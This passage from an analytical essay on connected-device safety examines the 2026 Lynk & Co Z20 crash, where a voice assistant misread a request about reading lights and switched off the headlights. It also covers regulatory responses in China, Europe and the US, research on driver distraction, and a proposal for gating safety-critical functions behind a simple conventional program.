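| Remedy | Proof required | Waiting time | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating a phone line | Evidence of abuse | Two business days | A false statement about a partner |
| Ending remote access to a car | Title or court order | Two business days | One co-owner cuts off the other |
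| Hiding a car's location | None, or the account's mobile number | None | A thief hides a stolen car |

Read literally, Senate Bill 1394 lets either spouse on a joint title cut off the other's access to the car's connected services. A court order awarding the car to one of them takes priority, but an abuser may act before there is an order. The harm is limited because the other spouse still owns the car and can drive it. In a home, losing access this way could leave someone unable to unlock the door or turn on the heating.

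That is a reason to make basic functions work without the account. Geeng and Roesner recommended mechanical switches, and Zeng and Roesner suggested letting anyone near a device operate it, as with an ordinary light switch. A woman whose husband turns off the heating from a hotel could then turn it back on without a password, a court order or a call to the manufacturer. These measures would not stop him from watching through a camera, and would not help much if he were home and could use the same switch.

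## The voice command that switched off a car's headlights

A manual switch matters even more in a moving car, where the driver may have only seconds to undo what the software has done. On 25 February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, was on an unlit highway in China and asked the car's voice assistant to turn off all the reading lights. The car turned off its headlights and soon hit the guardrail.

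### In the dark at highway speed

A dashcam filmed the crash, and the owner posted the video on social media. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that the occupants seem to be talking normally just after the impact. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese motoring news service, said the car's speed was high but gave no figure. It reported that the driver panicked and could not switch the headlights back on in time. A later report from the same service added that the assistant had not responded to several attempts to wake it, and that there were no reports of injuries.

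A spoken request and its answer can easily take five seconds. If the car was doing 100 km/h, it would have travelled 139 metres in that time. A driver who instead reacted promptly and braked hard would still have needed roughly 100 metres to stop. It is unclear whether the Z20 had a stalk or knob within reach that would have restored the lights at once.

### From "reading lights" to headlights

A person would understand "turn off all reading lights", but according to Internet Info Agency, the car's software treated it as "turn off all vehicle lights". Either the speech recognition lost the word "reading", or it transcribed the request correctly and a later program matched it to the wrong function. Engineers would fix these two errors differently, but they cannot eliminate either.

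The car then carried out the command without checking whether the result was safe. It must have had data showing that it was moving and that its headlights were on, and either fact was a reason to check the command. The Z20 has a centralised electronic architecture, in which shared computers control many functions that used to have separate controls. In an older car, the reading-light switch isn't connected to the headlights, so it can't turn them off. Internet Info Agency blames the Z20's design for not isolating the permissions for safety-critical functions well enough.

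Finally, the driver had no quick way to turn the headlights back on, or did not find one. Trying the assistant again meant relying on the system that had just failed.

A manual control also helped in a less dangerous case. Huang Lin (2026), writing for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a video from Hainan in which a ride-hailing driver repeatedly shouts at his car to close the sunroof during a downpour. The assistant did nothing, everyone got wet, and the driver eventually closed the sunroof by hand. An engineer told Huang that rain, wind and road noise can drown out a voice, and that damp can affect a microphone in the roof. Voice control is therefore less reliable when the sunroof is open in a storm, even though the driver then wants it to work quickly.

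The missing safety check was the most important of these weaknesses to fix. A rule that keeps the headlights on while the car is moving in the dark works even if the software completely misunderstands the command.

### Blocking a phrase or blocking a function

After the crash, people tried similar commands in other cars. Internet Info Agency reported how several brands' cars responded to spoken requests to turn off the outside lights.

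| Brand or model | Response |
|---|---|
| Zeekr | Obeyed "turn off all lights" while driving |
| Deepal S05 | Obeyed the same command |
| XPeng | Obeyed only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Obeyed only with the car in Park |

Ismail, citing the news site CnEVPost, reports that most of the cars that owners tested rejected a specific command to turn off the headlights, but a vague one about "all lights" worked on some models. This suggests that engineers had foreseen the danger but blocked particular phrases instead of the function itself, and no list of phrases will cover every way people can refer to a headlight.

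Lynk & Co announced on 26 February, the day after the crash, that it had sent cars an update over the internet. Drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. Zeekr, which, like Lynk & Co, belongs to the carmaker Geely, told Yicai that it had improved how its software interprets vague commands and had begun checking the safety-related functions of all its models. Lynk & Co's remedy is stronger because it still works when the software misinterprets a command. Zeekr's remedy, as the company described it, depends on better interpretation, so the software might still misinterpret an unusual phrase.

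According to an industry report that Huang cites, 84.7 percent of new cars in China, or 19.4 million vehicles, came with voice control in 2025. The share was 91 percent for electric and plug-in hybrid cars and 76 percent for petrol cars. These figures don't measure how many drivers use voice control or how many cars let it control the headlights.

### An apology, an update and no recall

The driver gave an instruction about the reading lights, but the software applied it to the headlights. Lynk & Co had already decided that a voice command could switch off the headlights while the car was moving. The driver was supervising the car and must have noticed the mistake immediately, unlike Vasquez at Tempe or McGee at Key Largo, who were looking elsewhere. The driver was also responsible for stopping the car or restoring the lights, but had very little time to do either.

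Mu Jun, a senior executive of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo, confirmed that a voice command had turned off the headlights, and promised that the update would prevent a repeat. The Z20 runs LYNK Flyme Auto, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026). To the company's credit, Mu did not shift the blame to a software supplier or to the driver. Who paid for the damage is not public. Chinese law makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless, so the owner may have had a claim.

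Zhang Xiang, who heads an international association of vehicle engineers, told the state-run Global Times that the problem reflected a stage in the development of smart cars rather than a failure of product quality (*Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue*, 2026). He expects voice recognition to need another five to ten years or more to mature. If he is right, carmakers have even more reason to keep it from controlling the headlights until then. The car would easily count as defective under Florida's consumer-expectation test, because nobody expects a request about a reading lamp to turn off the headlights.

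Lynk & Co did not formally recall the cars, though some experts thought it should have, according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The over-the-air update reached owners much faster than a garage visit would have, but a company can issue a recall and still fix the cars remotely. Waymo's school bus recall was also a software update, and it came with a public filing that explained the fault, while Lynk & Co's owners got a social media post.

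### Nineteen controls that drivers can feel

Thirteen days before the crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft national standard that would require physical controls for 19 functions. The crash later gave the ministry a vivid example to support its proposal. The draft would revise a 2016 standard on the symbols for a car's controls and warning lights, which the ministry considers out of date now that large screens have replaced so many buttons.

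Huang groups the 19 functions into gear selection, lights and warnings, wipers and demisting, emergency control of the windows, and emergency devices. Carmakers could no longer make a touchscreen the only way to change gear. GoAuto (2026) also lists driver-assistance features and an on/off switch for electric cars. Each control would need a surface of at least 10 by 10 millimetres, a fixed position, and feedback the driver can feel or hear. Basic functions would have to keep working if the car's computer crashed or lost power, according to Carz (2026).

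That last requirement addresses the driver's problem on the highway, since it provides a control that does not depend on the assistant. However, the lighting controls that press reports give as examples are indicators and hazard lights, not the headlight switch. Even a compulsory headlight switch would let the driver turn the lights back on, but it would not stop software from turning them off. To prevent the original mistake, China would also need a rule on what voice commands may do in a moving car.

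Sources disagree about the timetable. *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. But the clauses on physical controls would apply to new models only from January 2028, and to models already approved from July 2028. Chinese and foreign press reports give July 2027 instead. Reporters may have confused the draft with a standard on automated driving from the same consultation, for which SESEC gives that date, or the ministry may have changed its plans.

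The consultation closed on 13 April. The standard was still a draft on 17 August, according to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026). Mobility Global's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard* reports that the ministry has issued the final automated driving standard.

Bai Haotian (2026), a motoring columnist at The Beijing News, welcomed the draft but warned that some carmakers might comply with cheap, badly placed buttons. The size and feedback requirements rule out the worst of these, but they cannot ensure that a driver finds the right button in a panic.

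### Stars in Europe, guidelines in America

Europe uses safety ratings for this. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP, which awards new cars up to five stars, has marked down cars that put safety-critical functions only on a touchscreen, heise's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* reports. To earn five stars, a car needs physical controls for the indicators, wipers, hazard lights, horn and emergency call, according to Internet Info Agency. The list does not include headlights. Carmakers don't have to comply, but losing a star can reduce sales.

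American federal rules require certain controls to be within reach of a driver wearing a seat belt, but they generally allow touchscreens. In voluntary guidelines from 2013, NHTSA advised carmakers to design screen tasks so that drivers look away from the road for no more than about two seconds at a time and 12 seconds in total. Those guidelines do not cover voice commands. In 2026 the agency was seeking approval for an experiment on how different "drive modes" affect drivers' attention compared with standard interfaces.

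China's approach would be the strictest, because a carmaker could not sell a new model without the controls. But a legal list changes slowly, while a rating body can revise its criteria every few years. As their publishers and the press describe them, none of these measures would have required the Z20 to reject the command that led to the crash, because they cover how a driver operates a function, not what the software is allowed to do.

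### Is talking to a car safer than touching a screen?

The best argument for voice control is that drivers can keep their eyes on the road. *Voice Commands*, a page in Tesla's owner's manual, presents it as a way to change settings such as wiper speed without using the touchscreen.

Experiments partly support this. In 2020 Britain's Transport Research Laboratory tested drivers in a simulator while they used Apple CarPlay or Android Auto, which display a phone's apps on the dashboard. With CarPlay, drivers reacted 57 percent more slowly than usual when they used the touchscreen and 36 percent more slowly when they used voice. With Android Auto, the figures were 53 and 30 percent. Voice control removed about two-fifths of the delay, but drivers still reacted much more slowly than when they were only driving.

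Part of the remaining delay is mental, because a driver has to work out what to say, listen to the reply and notice any mistake. In 2015 David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah tested the voice systems of ten new cars and found that, in the worst case, drivers could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after finishing a task. Those systems were clumsier than today's, but misunderstandings still happen. Huang reports that infotainment systems, including their voice controls, have topped the complaints of Chinese electric-car owners in J.D. Power's surveys for three years running.

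A voice command for headlights is best compared with a button. In 2022 the Swedish magazine Vi Bilägare timed drivers doing four sets of simple tasks at 110 km/h, such as adjusting the heating and the radio. The tasks took 10 seconds and 306 metres of driving in a 2005 Volvo with ordinary buttons, and 44.9 seconds and 1,372 metres in the slowest of the touchscreen cars. The test was small and the cars differed in more than their controls, but the gap is very large. Internet Info Agency credits Euro NCAP with a similar finding, that drivers need 1.2 seconds to turn on hazard lights with a button and 4.7 with a touchscreen, but it does not identify the study, so the finding deserves less weight.

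ADAC, Germany's main motoring association, has found that new cars are getting harder to operate. According to heise, their average mark for ease of use worsened from 2.3 in 2019 to 2.7 in 2025, on a scale where lower is better.

Voice control is thus a good replacement for typing an address on a screen, which can't be done well with a button, but a poor replacement for a light switch. A driver can find a familiar switch by touch in under a second, and it always controls the same lights.

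### When a language model interprets the request

None of the reports on the Z20 identifies a large language model as the cause. An older assistant with a fixed list of intents can also pick the wrong lamp, but its makers can test what each intent does. A language model accepts almost any wording and may infer a goal that nobody stated. If a passenger says "it's too bright to sleep", the model might dim the cabin lights, as the passenger wants, or choose some other light.

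A language model would probably handle "turn off all reading lights" better, because it can use the whole sentence and information about cars from its training. It could also respond to "lights off" with a clarifying question. But engineers would find it hard to prove that it will do so every time, because they cannot test every possible sentence, and a new version of the model may respond differently to a sentence that the old one handled well. Ismail therefore argues that carmakers should keep anything critical to safe driving separate from voice control, especially when AI interprets the commands.

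They can do this without making the model perfect. The model can send requests to a small conventional program that controls the lights, and that program can block any request to turn off the headlights while the car is moving. Engineers can test the program thoroughly because it uses only a few inputs, such as the car's speed and gear.

This separation will matter more as cars get more software of this kind. China's society of automotive engineers expects that by 2030 one main AI agent in the car will coordinate several others, according to Global Times. A request may then pass through several programs that each interpret it, and an error by any of them could affect the lights unless the last one checks what it receives.

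### When to act, ask or refuse

How a car should respond to a command depends on how much harm a misunderstanding could do and whether the driver could undo it in time. Headlights are easy to switch back on in a garage, but on the highway the car reached the guardrail before the driver could do so. Who is speaking also matters, and some cars use several microphones to estimate which seat a voice comes from. The seat is often more useful to know than the speaker's identity, because the person in the driver's seat is responsible for the driving and the car can locate a voice without storing anyone's voiceprint.

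The following table applies these considerations to a few commands, on the assumption that a human is driving or supervising the car.

| Command | Car | Speaker's seat | Can the driver undo it in time? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the window" | Parked | Any | Yes | Act, unless the child lock is on |
| "Open the window" | Moving | Driver's | Yes | Act, on the driver's window only |
| "Open the window" | Moving | Rear | Perhaps not, if a child leans out | Ask the driver |
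| "Lights off" | Parked | Driver's | Yes | Ask which lights |
| "Lights off" | Moving | Any | Not at night | Refuse for the headlights; offer the cabin lights |
| "Headlights on" | Either | Any | Yes | Act |
| "Change lane" | Moving, driver assistance on | Driver's | Only at the start | Ask for confirmation with the indicator stalk |
| "Change lane" | Moving | Any other | Only at the start | Refuse |

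The two headlight commands get different answers because the mistakes are not equally serious. Turning the lights on by accident wastes a little electricity, so a passenger's voice is enough to turn them on. Turning them off by accident can cause a crash, and a driver with a good reason to turn them off can use the switch.

Asking the driver to confirm a command is not always safer than refusing it. A spoken "Do you want to turn off the headlights?" distracts the driver, and the software may mishear the answer, as the Echo in Portland did. A three-second delay hardly matters for a household purchase, but a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

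Changing lane is harder to judge. Driver-assistance systems can already do it, and a driver supervising one may find it natural to tell the car what to do next. But "change lane" does not specify left or right, and the driver still has to check for traffic. Moving the indicator stalk specifies the direction and shows that the request came from someone at the controls. It also makes the spoken command nearly pointless, since the driver could have just used the stalk.
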